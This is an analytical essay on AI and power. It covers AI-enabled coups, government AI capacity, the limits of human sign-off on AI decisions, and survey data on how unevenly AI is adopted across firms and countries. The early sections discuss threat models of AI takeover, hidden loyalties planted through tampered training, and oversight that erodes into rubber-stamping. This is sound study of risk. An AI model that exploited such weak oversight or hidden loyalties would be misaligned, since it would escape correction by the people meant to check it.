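Davidson and colleagues recommend safeguards such as audits for hidden loyalties, openness about what models can do, monitoring of how people use them, and protection against insiders who might tamper with training. They admit that a powerful leader could remove many of these while seizing power. Government oversight and terms of service that the software enforces would be harder for one person to remove. They argue that even powerful people have reason to support such limits, because none can be sure who would end up in control.

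A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* suggested that some leaders might instead respond by putting their own allies in charge of AI companies, so that any coup would at least favour their side. Another replied that only one small group can win in this way and that allies often turn on each other, so sharing power is safer. That is a good reason for leaders to cooperate, but it is weak evidence that they will. The first commenter pointed out that both superpowers kept installing dictators of doubtful loyalty during the Cold War.

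Readers also argued about whether preventing coups could make an AI takeover more likely. If a human takeover would destroy 10% of the future's value and an AI takeover would destroy all of it, anyone who put the risk of an AI takeover above 10% should prefer a human takeover that reliably prevented one. But a human takeover might not reliably do so. Someone attempting a coup would have to give AI systems the power to use force while most people opposed him, so he could not easily use people to keep those systems under control.

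### A government that falls behind

Vaintrob worries about a government with too little AI. Her evidence dates from April 2025 or earlier. Between 2017 and 2023, AI jobs rose from 0.5% to 2% of private-sector job advertisements in the US, but stayed at about 0.25% in the public sector. In her main text, she describes this as a fourfold difference, but these figures imply an eightfold one. Private employers also advertised salaries about 50% higher.

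In a survey by Amazon's cloud business in late 2024, only 12% of 839 technology managers in government, education, health care and non-profits said that their organisation had adopted generative AI, while more than 28% of American adults used it for work. This comparison is weak because it is between adoption by organisations and use by individuals. Officials may use chatbots even if their office has not adopted generative AI. Use among government employees was much higher in the survey that the AI Futures Project cited.

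She reports that federal agencies had committed $675 million to AI contracts by August 2023. The Defense Department accounted for 82% of that, although its share of federal technology spending had historically been 40–50%. All the other agencies together had $118 million. In their 2025 budget requests, agencies asked for an average of $270,000 each to support their AI offices, while the Defense Department proposed $435 million.

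Civilian agencies reported more than twice as many uses of AI in 2024 as in 2023, and OpenAI launched a version of ChatGPT for government in January 2025. Vaintrob still expected the gap to widen, because most of the obstacles to adoption were long-standing. Agencies struggle to hire technical staff, their computer systems are outdated, and officials gain little by taking a risk on something new. The General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for other agencies, wanted a popular AI code editor called Cursor but had to choose another tool because Cursor's maker didn't plan to seek the required federal security approval.

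She adds that a constant delay can produce a growing gap. If the best AI's score on some scale is 4 and doubles each year, a government two years behind has AI that scores 1, so the gap is 3. Two years later the scores are 16 and 4, and the gap is 12. The ratio is still four to one, though, so this argument applies only where the absolute difference matters.

A government that is far behind in adopting AI may not understand a new threat in time or be able to tell whether companies are obeying its rules. Vaintrob compares this to the 2008 financial crisis, which she attributes partly to regulators' failure to understand an increasingly complex financial sector. She also worries that companies that use AI well can spend more on lobbying and do it better, and that an agency without its own experts has to trust what its suppliers tell it.

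### Collapse or a late rush

Vaintrob describes two bad outcomes. In one, which she calls state capacity collapse, the federal government never catches up and becomes largely ineffective or easy to exploit. AI companies would then in effect regulate themselves, and a developer might release a model that nobody could control.

In the other, the government adopts AI slowly until a crisis and then does it all at once. Vaintrob later gave examples of possible triggers, such as a foreign hack that exposed how weak federal systems were, or a terrorist attack that an agency had been too slow to prevent. Officials under that pressure would have less time to test systems or train staff. By then the models would be more powerful and so more dangerous to deploy carelessly, and there might be fewer companies to buy from, which would weaken the government's bargaining position.

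Her proposals are meant to avoid both. She would speed up purchasing by letting one agency rely on another's security approval, raise pay for technical staff and put government data in order. She would start with agencies whose work bears directly on AI risk, such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which could test new models, and the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls. She argues that safeguards should be few and easy to follow, because overworked agencies will drop burdensome ones in a crisis, when they need them most. She also wants backup systems and qualified people who could take over if an automated system failed.

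In case this doesn't work, she suggests building capacity outside the federal government. Independent auditors could test models if the government couldn't, and countries such as Britain and the Netherlands could host institutions to govern AI. Teams of experts could stand ready to join agencies in an emergency. One reader doubted that last idea because an agency would still have to approve the outsiders' tools and train its staff to use them, and those steps are what make governments slow.

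### Objections to faster adoption

Readers of the essay raised the more basic problem that a government dependent on AI has a reason not to restrict it, because restrictions would disrupt its own work. One critic argued that if Microsoft Office turned out to be dangerous, a ban would be less likely because so many offices rely on it. Vaintrob, who had listed this kind of dependence as a risk, replied that a government with no expertise, or with only one supplier, would be even easier to influence. She added that a government without AI would govern the technology badly or leave the job to private companies.

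The same critic pointed out that governments often act against their people's interests, so a more capable government is not always a better one. Vaintrob agreed and said this worried her somewhat, but she thought having almost no effective governance would be worse. Her judgement is about the United States, and it is harder to defend for a country whose government already jails its opponents.

They also disagreed about what is holding regulation back. The critic thought that politicians lacked the will to regulate AI, not the competence, and gave California's SB 1047, a proposed AI safety law, as an example of a bill that was written well enough. Vaintrob answered that a government needs both. Writing a law that requires safety tests takes some skill, but noticing when a company hasn't done them may be harder.

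AI alone doesn't supply that competence. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) cites a field study of a tax department that used a model to detect fake companies. Inspectors confirmed that the companies the model found did not exist, but the department acted slowly and inconsistently because it had no clear process for following up.

Vaintrob's argument about dependence is stronger than the critic's, at least while several companies compete to supply the government. Her claim that gradual adoption is much safer than a rush is plausible, but when the critic asked for evidence, she offered only her confidence in it.

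### When the state catches up

A state with better AI can watch companies more closely, but it also needs fewer people who might refuse an improper order. Bullock and colleagues describe this using Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson's argument that free societies live in a "narrow corridor" between a state that is too strong and one that is too weak. AI could push a country out of this corridor by giving the state enough surveillance and control to become despotic, or by giving private groups so much power that the state no longer governs them. Vaintrob used the same idea in her reply to the critic.

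The effect depends partly on which bodies adopt AI. Under the two arguments together, federal AI spending in 2023 seems backwards, because most of the money was going to the Department of Defense and very little to the civilian agencies that might check AI companies. But military contracts also cover tasks like logistics and maintenance, so the totals don't show how many decisions AI was taking over from soldiers.

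A similar imbalance exists between the branches of government. LawAI's *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law* observes that the executive has more responsibilities than Congress or the courts, and so more chances to use AI. Congress also struggles to act as a single body. Rozenshtein (2025) argues in *The Unitary Artificial Executive* that AI will concentrate power in the presidency. DiNapoli (2026) reports his view that practical difficulty has always limited presidents more than the constitution has. Presidents have authority over far more officials than they can supervise, and AI could remove much of that difficulty without a coup.

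Whether this is bad depends on how the officials used their independence, since they can delay an illegal order but also obstruct a policy that voters chose. LawAI notes that reasonable people disagree about how far bureaucratic friction is a proper check, and it doesn't regard an executive with strong AI as a problem in itself.

It also matters whether AI helps officials or replaces them. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) makes this distinction about fragile states and suggests that AI could either strengthen their institutions or erode them. For example, an agency with 1,000 inspectors that makes a million decisions a year could keep them all and give them AI to investigate more thoroughly, or it could keep 50 to approve what the AI decides. A survey might count both as full adoption. In the second case, each inspector would have to approve about 87 decisions every working day,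 with five and a half minutes for each. If a minister told the agency to harass a rival's business, there would also be 950 fewer people who could refuse or tell a journalist.

Having a person approve each decision is therefore not enough. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) argues that a reviewer needs usable evidence, time to assess it, the authority to intervene and a way to change the outcome. The 50 inspectors might have the authority to intervene but too little evidence, time or ability to change the outcome.

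Developers could also build the refusal into the AI. A reader of *AI-enabled coups* proposed never training a model that simply obeys, even for internal use, so that no version would help with a coup. A reply called this plausible. This approach would restore part of the check that human officials provide, as long as nobody could retrain the model, but it would also give developers a lot of influence over which government orders count as legitimate.

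*Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* (O'Keefe, 2026) proposes giving that decision to Congress. The executive would need congressional approval before using advanced AI in the functions most open to abuse. This fits both arguments fairly well, because NIST could adopt testing tools quickly while an AI system for domestic surveillance would have to wait for a vote. The proposal offers less protection when the president's party controls Congress and does what the president wants.

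A new government inherits the rules written for its predecessor. *AI Governance under Political Turnover* (2026) warns that when AI checks official decisions against stable criteria, later politicians may be able to study those criteria from inside the state and learn which decisions will pass. Human officials are less predictable, which is usually a fault but makes them harder to game.

### Concentration and correction

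Even extreme concentration of power is not a catastrophe by itself. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that anyone who predicts one also has to explain how the power becomes harmful and why nobody can correct it. They apply the same test to delegation, arguing that people who hand decisions to AI have not lost control for good if they can still take the decisions back, replace the system or change the rules.

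The steps can be written as a product:

Chance of catastrophe = chance of concentration × chance of serious abuse if power is concentrated × chance that correction fails if there is abuse

Multiplying invented values of 50%, 20% and 10% gives 1%. If the last value, the chance that correction fails, rises from 10% to 80%, the result rises to 8%, even though power is no more likely to become concentrated.

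Davidson and colleagues do explain the last step. Soldiers who disobey, workers who strike and employees who report wrongdoing are among the main checks on abuses of power, and in their account AI replaces all of them. The objection is therefore stronger against a simple worry about one company's market share than against their argument. It still has some force, because their scenario also requires rival companies, foreign governments and the rest of the armed forces to fail to stop the plot. Permanent loss of control needs a further argument, since people have overthrown many dictators. Davidson and colleagues expect a regime that no longer needs human supporters to be unusually stable, but this is untested because no such regime has existed.

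Vaintrob explains only part of how oversight could fail. A regulator without AI may miss what a company is doing, but courts, journalists and competitors might notice, and a government that is bad at using AI can still cut off a data centre's electricity. Cutting the electricity is a check only while the government can manage without what the data centre provides. Dependence on the data centre could remove this check gradually, as *Gradual Disempowerment* describes, without a coup or any single decision that someone could reverse.

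## How uneven adoption is among firms, people and countries

All four views make assumptions about who uses AI and how heavily. Published adoption rates vary widely, mostly because sources differ on which businesses to count and what counts as use. In 2026, reputable sources put the share of businesses using AI at 20%, 56% and nearly 90%. The underlying pattern is still fairly consistent. Some use of AI is common in rich countries and large firms, heavy use is much rarer, and large firms are adopting AI faster than small ones.

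### American firms

The best evidence on ordinary firms comes from the Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which the US Census Bureau runs every two weeks. Allen (2026) describes its design in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a Federal Reserve note. The Bureau draws a new sample of 1.2 million businesses each year, divides it into groups of 200,000, and contacts each group every 12 weeks. In late 2025, about 20,000 businesses answered each round, roughly one in ten of those contacted. This low response rate would bias the results if firms that use AI were more or less willing to reply than others, but the mix of small and large firms among the replies is close to the mix among all firms.

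The survey asks whether a business has used AI in any of its functions in the past two weeks. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), 19.8% had done so in the period ending on 3 May 2026. The rate had stayed between 17% and 20% since December. The differences between kinds of firm were much larger than the change over those months:

| Firms | Share using AI, spring 2026 |
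|---|---|
| All | 19.8% |
| 250 or more employees | 37% |
| 100 to 249 employees | 32% |
| 4 or fewer employees | Less than 20% |
| Information sector | 39.7% |
| Finance and insurance | 33.9% |
| Retail | About 14% |

Between December and May, AI use rose among firms with at least 20 employees but did not change significantly among smaller ones. This is a problem for the view that delay gives defenders time, because delay helps organisations that are slowly preparing, and on this evidence the smallest firms were making little progress.

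Between November 2025 and January 2026, the Bureau asked firms extra questions about how deeply they use AI. These covered 15 business functions, such as marketing and human resources, and the tasks for which workers use AI. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) analyses the answers and finds that 18% of firms used AI in at least one function, but 57% of these adopters used it in three or fewer. Only about 8% of all firms (18% × 43%) therefore used it in four or more.

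The most common uses were sales and marketing (52% of adopters), strategy and business development (45%) and IT (41%). Using AI to write advertisements doesn't protect a firm from hackers. IT is probably the use closest to security, and only about 7% of all firms use AI for it. An adoption rate of 18% or 20% therefore likely overstates how many firms could be using AI to defend themselves.

In 23% of firms, workers used AI for their own tasks. Since only 18% of firms used it in a business function, at least 5% had staff who used AI without the firm formally adopting it. This supports the AI Futures Project's point that people don't wait for their employers. But this informal use was also narrow, with 65% of firms limiting it to three tasks or fewer, most often writing, analysing documents and searching for information. Two thirds of users relied on AI only to help people with tasks, and just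 2% of firms had cut jobs because of it.

### Counting firms or counting jobs

Bonney and colleagues found an adoption rate of 18% among firms, or 32% when they weighted firms by number of employees. Among very large firms in information, professional services and finance, the rate was 50–60% unweighted and 60–70% weighted.

Weighting makes such a difference because a few firms employ most people. Allen reports that firms with at least 250 employees make up 0.9% of American firms but have 56.2% of the jobs. Suppose that 37% of these firms use AI and 18% of all the others do:

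- Share of firms using AI: 0.9% × 37% + 99.1% × 18% = about 18%
- Share of jobs in firms using AI: 56.2% × 37% + 43.8% × 18% = about 29%

Large firms have little effect on the first figure but largely determine the second. The actual weighted figure is slightly above 29%, probably because the very largest firms use AI more than those with just over 250 staff.

Both figures measure adoption by firms, not the share of workers who use AI. A bank with 50,000 employees counts in full towards the weighted rate even if only its marketing department uses AI. The weighted rate is the better guide to effects on output or employment. The unweighted rate is more relevant if an attacker needs only one badly prepared organisation, because even a supplier with five employees can give the attacker access.

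The wording of the question also affects the result. Until November 2025, the Census survey asked about AI used "in producing goods or services". When the Bureau changed this to any business function, the reported rate for manufacturing jumped by 7.5 percentage points, or 159%, which implies a rise from about 5% to about 12%. A chart that spans the change will show a burst of adoption that is largely an effect of the new question. Under the old wording, the rate for all firms had grown by 68% in a year, but from less than 6%.

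### Why other business figures are higher

The investor Nathan Benaich maintains *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026), which compares the Census rate with two other widely quoted figures, one from the business spending platform Ramp and one from the consulting firm McKinsey. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026) reports the McKinsey survey in full.

| Source | Whom it covers | What counts as adoption | Result |
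|---|---|---|---|
| U.S. Census Bureau | A representative sample of American businesses | Using AI in a business function in the past two weeks | 19.8%, early May 2026 |
| Ramp | American businesses that use its platform | Paying for an AI product during the month | 55.9%, September 2026 |
| Tinkoff and colleagues | 1,719 people in 97 countries | Saying that their organisation regularly uses AI in at least one function | Nearly 90%, May and June 2026 |

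Ramp's data record payments, so they don't depend on anyone's memory or interpretation. But firms that manage their spending on Ramp are probably more digital than the average shop or builder. The data also miss free tools and anything a firm buys outside Ramp, and they include subscriptions that nobody uses.

McKinsey's 90% figure comes largely from big organisations. More than a third of respondents (36%) worked for organisations with over $1 billion in annual revenue, and McKinsey weighted the answers by each country's share of the world economy. One person answers for the whole organisation, and a company with 20 departments counts as an adopter even if only one of them uses AI. The figure is plausible for the organisations McKinsey surveyed, but it can't be used to estimate how many firms worldwide use AI.

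Allen makes a similar comparison for late 2025 and finds a gap that is harder to explain. In the Survey of Business Uncertainty, the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta asks senior executives about their firms. Their answers implied that 78% of workers were at firms that had adopted AI, while the Census rate was 18% of firms, a gap of 60 percentage points. Allen thinks much of the gap comes from the weight each survey gives to large firms. But weighting the Census answers by employment, as Bonney and colleagues did, raises the rate only to 32%, which accounts for 14 of the 60 points.

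Allen suggests other causes that may explain more of the gap. The Census Bureau originally designed its questions to capture substantial use, and respondents may still ignore small uses. Executives may feel pressure to say they are using AI to become more efficient. Some people who fill in the Census form don't know what their colleagues do, although about 10% admit this by answering "do not know".

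The Census figures probably understate AI use when any use counts. In the Real-Time Population Survey, which questions individuals, 41% of the workforce said in November 2025 that they used generative AI at work. The Census supplement also gives 41%, but as the share of jobs in firms where at least some workers use AI. Both figures could be right only if nearly everyone in those firms used it. The survey of individuals also includes people who don't work for businesses, such as government staff, but they are unlikely to account for the whole discrepancy. The Census figures still seem the most trustworthy for serious, firm-wide use.

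### Large firms are pulling ahead

McKinsey's survey is more useful for comparing its own respondents. Among those at organisations with at least $1 billion in revenue, 54% said that AI was scaling across the enterprise, compared with a third of those at smaller organisations. The share of large organisations scaling AI agents, which carry out a series of steps with little supervision, rose from 27% to 40% in a year. The share of smaller ones stayed at about 22%, so the gap grew from about 5 percentage points to 18.

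The "smaller" companies in McKinsey's survey include some with hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue, so the survey tells us little about very small businesses. McKinsey also advises companies on AI and gains if they worry about falling behind. But the Census Bureau, which has no such interest, surveyed much smaller firms too and found that adoption grew among firms with more than 20 employees but not among those with fewer. The agreement between two such different surveys is good evidence that the adoption gap between larger and smaller firms widened in 2026.

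AI adoption varies with a firm's age as well as its size. Allen cites studies finding that younger firms, which also tend to be small, are active users of AI. Another study Allen cites found a sudden rise in new AI-related businesses in 2023, after the launch of ChatGPT. A table by firm size groups a new three-person software company, which may use AI for nearly everything, with a three-person shop that is 40 years old.

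Even the leaders have had trouble turning AI use into profit. In the McKinsey survey, 80% of respondents said AI had made them more productive, but only 37% attributed any of their organisation's operating profit to it, about the same share as a year earlier. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's comparison of AI with electric power, which was slow to produce gains.

### How heavily people use AI

The Real-Time Population Survey also asks how often people use generative AI at work. In November 2025, 35% of American workers had used it in the previous week, but only 12% had used it daily. Both shares and the total number of users had grown by about a third in a year, so daily users remained about 29% of everyone who used it at work. More workers were using it, but this measure shows no sign that the typical user was becoming more dependent on it.

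The executives in the Atlanta survey, who decide how their firms adopt AI, were mostly light users themselves. About 35% used it for up to an hour a week, and another 29% used it for between one and five hours.

How often people use AI is a poor measure of how deeply they use it, now that they can hand it long tasks. A programmer who gives an agent a week's work on Monday and checks it on Friday uses AI less often than someone who asks a chatbot for one recipe a day. Data from AI companies can help because they record what people do rather than what they remember doing, although each company's data cover only its own customers.

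OpenAI calls the gap between what its models can do and what most people do with them a "capability overhang". It has reported that power users use its models' more advanced abilities seven times as much as typical users, and that there is a threefold gap between countries. The first figure depends partly on how OpenAI defines a power user, since a stricter definition would produce a larger multiple. OpenAI also has a commercial reason to present light use as a problem, because it sells heavier use. A large gap is still believable, since even among OpenAI's own researchers, the heaviest users use more than ten times as much AI as the median researcher.

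Gaps in breadth and depth multiply. Suppose one country has 1.8 times as many AI users per head as another, and each of its users uses the stronger abilities three times as much. The first country then uses those abilities 5.4 times as much per head, but a survey of who uses AI would show only the 1.8-fold gap in users.

Heavy use is also concentrated in a few kinds of work. In a January report, Anthropic (2026) identified more than 3,000 work tasks in a million conversations with its chatbot and a million records from business customers. The ten most common tasks made up 24% of the chatbot conversations, and fixing software errors alone made up 6%. Among business customers who connect their own programs to Claude, the top ten tasks made up 32% of the records, up from 28% three months earlier, even though AI models had become capable of more kinds of work. Fixing software errors accounted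 for one in ten of these records.

### Microsoft's comparison of countries

Microsoft publishes the most complete estimates by country. It uses anonymised telemetry, the technical data that its products send back, to count how many people appear to be using generative AI. It then adjusts this count for each country's population, internet access, and mix of operating systems and devices. This gives an estimate of the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product at least once during the period.

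The first figures in the table below come from Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026), and those for early 2026 come from its *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026). Microsoft released its second-quarter estimates for 147 economies on 21 September, according to MediaPost's *Microsoft Tracks AI Adoption, U.S. Stalls* (2026). The regional figures for that quarter appear in a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026). The Global North roughly means the richer countries, and the Global South the poorer ones.

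| Period | North | South | Gap in percentage points | North ÷ South |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 | 1.75 |
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 | 1.75 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 | 1.79 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 | 1.78 |

The divide between the North and the South is widening in percentage points, as Microsoft says. In late 2025, adoption rose by 1.8 points in the North and 1.0 in the South, which Microsoft's first report described as growing almost twice as fast. Relative to where each started, though, the two grew at nearly the same rate (7.9% and 7.6%), and the ratio between them has barely changed since.

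The gap in points shows how many more people out of every 100 have some experience of AI in the North than in the South. That matters if, for example, people who use AI are better at recognising a fake message. The ratio shows whether the South is catching up in relative terms, and so far it isn't. But the figures don't prove that the two regions will keep diverging. If both rates grow and their ratio stays the same, the gap in points has to widen. If both doubled, to 57.6% and 32.4%, the gap would be about 25 points. They could not both double again, because the North would pass 100%, so the ratio must fall at some point.

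A third way to compare them is by time. The South gained 3.1 points in roughly the year between the first and last rows. At that pace it would need about two more years to reach the 22.9% that the North had in early 2025, which puts it around three years behind. This is probably the most useful of the three measures for Toner's adaptation buffer, which is also a length of time. But it doesn't show how long the South will take to adopt AI defences, since someone can use a chatbot for years without improving their security.

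More than two thirds of the people using generative AI live in the South, despite its lower rate of use, because its working-age population is much larger. The world rate in the second quarter was 18.8%, much closer to the South's rate than to the North's, which implies that about four fifths of the world's working-age people live in the South.

### Differences within the two regions

These averages hide large differences between countries. Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026) put the United Arab Emirates first in early 2026, at 70.1%. The United States, home to most of the leading developers, was 21st at 31.3%.

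Press accounts differ on what share of working-age people in the Emirates used generative AI in the second quarter. 凤凰网 gives 70.1%, while the Thai news site RYT9 (2026) gives 73.3%. The lower figure matches Microsoft's for the first quarter, so it is probably out of date. The two accounts agree on Singapore (64.3%), the world (18.8%) and the Global North (28.8%). Thailand's rate was 13.4%, less than a fifth of either figure for the Emirates.

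South Korea shows how quickly a country's position can change. Its adoption rate rose from 25.9% in the first half of 2025 to 40.6% in the second quarter of 2026. Microsoft gives three reasons: government policy, a craze for AI images in the style of the Japanese animation company Studio Ghibli, and models that had become much better at Korean. On a test based on the country's university entrance exam, the best model available free to the public in the GPT-3.5 period scored 16, GPT-4o scored 75 and GPT-5 scored 100. These changes came so close together that nobody can tell how much each contributed. But if better Korean was a large part of the cause, a developer in California could sharply raise adoption in a country by improving a model, without any change in that country's firms or laws.

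The World Bank's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* reports a much wider gap than Microsoft does. In May 2025, high-income countries had nearly 50 times as many ChatGPT visits per internet user as low-income countries, 8 times as many as lower-middle-income countries and 3 times as many as upper-middle-income countries.

The World Bank's ratio of 50 is compatible with Microsoft's ratio of 1.8 because they measure different things. Microsoft's Global South includes many middle-income countries, while the World Bank's low-income group contains only the poorest. Microsoft counts each user once, however often they use a chatbot, while the World Bank counts visits. The World Bank's figure also covers only ChatGPT, so it misses people who use other tools. Its ratio is per internet user, so the gap per person would be even wider, because fewer people in poor countries have internet access.

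### What Anthropic's index shows about income

Anthropic measures how heavily each country uses Claude with a simple ratio:

Usage index = country's share of all Claude use ÷ country's share of the world's working-age population

Anthropic's index divides a country's share of Claude use by its share of working-age people, so a country with 1% of the people and 2% of the use has an index of 2. In September 2025, Anthropic reported 4.6 for Singapore, 2.9 for Canada, 0.27 for India and 0.2 for Nigeria. An average working-age person in Singapore therefore used Claude about 23 times as much as one in Nigeria. The World Bank's *From predictions to practice* found that high-income countries averaged 2.02, about four times the average for middle-income countries. The index doesn't measure growth in overall use, because if everyone used Claude twice as much, no country's index would change.

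Anthropic found in its January report that a country with 1% more GDP per head tends to have 0.7% more Claude use per head. At that rate, a country ten times as rich per head would have about five times the use per head (10^0.7). Anthropic concluded that income explains uneven adoption well, and that the gaps between countries had not changed between August and November 2025.

A critical essay, *What does Anthropic's Latest Economic Index Data Really tell us?* (2026), reanalysed the same data by dividing the countries into low-, middle- and high-income groups, and found that the link between income and use was weaker within each group. In the middle-income group, after removing the Seychelles, income explained only about 17% of the variation in use, and 1% more income went with only 0.44% more use. The Seychelles had an extremely high usage index, perhaps because people elsewhere route their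 internet traffic through servers there.

The essay also points out that Claude is only part of the market, so a country where everyone prefers ChatGPT will look like one that has hardly adopted AI. The country figures also come from Anthropic's consumer product, where only 46% of use is for work, so they are weak evidence of how a country's firms are changing.

The criticism about the market is the stronger one. The link between income and adoption is weaker within each income group partly because the countries in a group have similar incomes. In the same way, age predicts height very well across a whole school but badly within a single class, even though the overall link is real. Income is a good guide to the difference in adoption between Norway and Nigeria, but it says little about the difference between two middle-income countries, where schooling, internet access, language and the popularity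 of rival products may matter more. A risk analyst could not tell from GDP which middle-income countries were falling behind.

The essay also disputes the claim that the gaps were stable. Over those three months, median growth in Claude use was 26% in high-income countries, 22% in low-income ones and 14% in middle-income ones. Three months is too short to settle this, as the essay acknowledges.

Inside the United States, Anthropic did find signs of convergence. It assumed that each state's index moves towards 1 according to this rule:

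New index = (old index)^β

If β is 1, the gaps between states don't change, and the smaller β is, the faster they close. Anthropic's simplest estimate was 0.77 per quarter, which would take a state from an index of 2 to about 1.7 in three months. But random error can look like convergence, because a state whose first reading was too high by chance will probably have a lower one next time. A method that reduces this problem gave 0.86 to 0.89. At those values, most of the gap between states would close in four to five years, still far faster than the half century or so that important 20th-century technologies took. The estimate rests on two readings three months apart, so it could easily be wrong. If it's right, adoption can even out quickly within a rich country while the gaps between countries persist.

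### Who uses AI in poorer countries

A national rate also doesn't show which people in a country use AI. In *Aggregate Gains from AI and Their Distribution*, written for the International Monetary Fund, Fan and Nguyen (2026) matched Claude conversations to occupations. They used five samples of a million conversations each, from January 2025 to February 2026, the last three of which recorded the user's country. They estimated how much time AI had saved on each task, valued it at local wages, and measured whether the savings went mainly to well-paid or badly paid occupations.

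Their concentration index is 0 if AI's benefits are spread across occupations in proportion to employment, and approaches 1 if the best-paid few get everything. Under the standard formula, a country where the best-paid 5% of workers got all the benefit would score 0.95. The United States scored 0.49 and Tanzania 0.98. Professionals make up fewer than 5% of Tanzania's workers, so almost everyone else, including nearly all farm workers, was getting very little directly from AI.

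This adds to Microsoft's rates, which don't show how AI use is spread across occupations. Two countries could each have 10% of their people using AI, but in one the users might include nurses, shopkeepers and clerks, and in the other mostly programmers. The second country may have specialists who can use AI to protect a bank or a ministry, but its clinics and small businesses would depend on those few people.

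Fan and Nguyen find that concentration is declining in many countries. It fell in 32 of 108 countries between August and November 2025, and in 53 of 110 over the next three months. This is weak evidence of a trend, because chance alone would produce a fall in about half the countries in any period. Fan and Nguyen also note that Claude's customers used to include an unusually large share of programmers, so Anthropic may simply have been attracting a wider range of customers.

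The dollar value is even less certain. Fan and Nguyen estimate that AI saves time worth $2.7 trillion a year in 86 countries, but the total ranges from $1.6 trillion to $6.1 trillion depending on how they scale up from Claude to the whole market. The hours saved are based on Claude's own estimates of how long each task would have taken a person.

AI use can be deep even where few people use it. Anthropic finds that people in countries with low use of Claude tend to give it longer tasks and more freedom to make decisions, and are less likely to work through a task with it step by step. One likely reason is that the first people to adopt AI in a poor country are technical users with a specific, valuable purpose. Students are another large group there, since coursework makes up a bigger share of use in poorer countries. Casual personal use is more common in rich countries.

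Firms, however, do seem to use AI more deeply in richer, better-governed countries. The Milken Institute, an economic think tank, reports that about a fifth of firms in Belgium, Ireland and the United Kingdom have moved beyond basic uses and built AI into their core processes, compared with about a tenth in Greece and Poland. Across about 18 European countries, this share correlated at 0.85 with the institute's score for the quality of a country's institutions. With so few countries, the data can't show whether good institutions cause deeper use, because countries with good institutions also tend to be richer.

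### Missing products and missing people

The company data are weakest where people use Chinese products. Anthropic doesn't operate in China, so neither its index nor the IMF study covers the country. Where a Chinese chatbot is popular, an index based on Claude use or ChatGPT visits will understate how much people use AI.

Microsoft tries to include these products. In late 2025, it estimated that the Chinese company DeepSeek had 89% of the market in China, 56% in Belarus, 49% in Cuba and 43% in Russia. It also estimated that DeepSeek's use in Africa was two to four times as high as in other regions. DeepSeek's chatbot is free and doesn't require a credit card, and Chinese companies such as Huawei promoted it in Africa. But Microsoft has to infer much of this from data on its own products. The estimates depend heavily on adjustments to that data where most people go online with phones that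 run no Microsoft software, so the figures for poor countries are probably the least reliable.

Microsoft sells AI services and cloud computing, so it also has a commercial interest, though a less direct one than OpenAI's. In its reports, it praises countries that invested early in digital infrastructure and government use of AI. This interest need not bias the numbers, but it does give Microsoft a reason to stress the widening gap in percentage points over the steady ratio. Anthropic has a similar interest in showing that its product matters, but it publishes the underlying data, which made the critical essay's test of its claims possible.

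DeepSeek's model is also open-weight. Someone who runs it on a private machine pays no subscription and sends nothing to the developer, so that person appears in neither Ramp's payments data nor the developer's usage logs. This probably matters little for estimates of ordinary economic use, but it matters more for estimates of misuse, because criminals have good reason to avoid services that keep records and are unlikely to answer surveys.

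Most of these measures also don't record which model people use. The Census Bureau counts a firm with an old customer-service chatbot and a firm with the newest coding agents as one adopter each. Microsoft likewise counts a person who tries a free chatbot once the same as a person who works with a frontier model all day. An adoption rate can therefore rise for years without showing whether people have switched to stronger models.

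## How soon frontier abilities become widely available

Release dates show fairly precisely when people could start using a model, but surveys rarely show which models they use. An ability that only a few developers have can spread in two ways. Other developers can wait until they can afford to train a model that matches it, which could take a small developer years. Or a well-funded developer can publish the weights of a matching model, which has recently happened within months. How long Toner's adaptation buffer lasts depends largely on how soon a developer publishes those weights.

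### Cheaper for everyone, better for the richest

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain the first route with what they call compute efficiency, the performance a developer gets for the money it spends on training compute. If i is the money, f_h turns money into computation and f_a turns computation into performance, then performance p is:

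p = f_a(f_h(i))

Both f_h and f_a improve over time, which has two effects. The access effect, which underlies Toner's argument, is that matching a given model gets cheaper, so more developers can do it. The performance effect is that a given budget buys a better model, so the developer with the largest budget reaches new abilities first.

Both effects can hold at once because they come from the same improvement. Suppose a leader spends $100 million on a model with a new ability, a small developer has $1 million, and the cost of matching any given model falls by a factor of f each year. After t years, matching the leader's first model costs $100 million ÷ f^t. That equals $1 million when f^t = 100, so:

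t = ln 100 ÷ ln f

The small developer waits about 4.2 years if f is 3 and two years if f is 10. By then, a leader that still spends $100 million is training a model that would have cost $10 billion at the start, so the small developer has matched the leader's old model but is still the same number of years behind its new one.

In practice, leaders spend more on each new model. Pilz and colleagues put the cost of training GPT-3 at about $4.6 million in 2020 and GPT-4 at a reported $100 million or less in 2023. If the leader in the example doubled its spending every year, its model three years later would cost $800 million. With f at 3, the small developer would need 6.1 years to match it (ln 800 ÷ ln 3).

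A leader's advantage shrinks when extra performance stops being useful. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and everyone else has since been able to catch up. Some dangerous abilities may have a similar ceiling. A model that can guide a novice through making a pathogen is already dangerous, so it matters little whether the leader has a better one, unless that one helps with defence.

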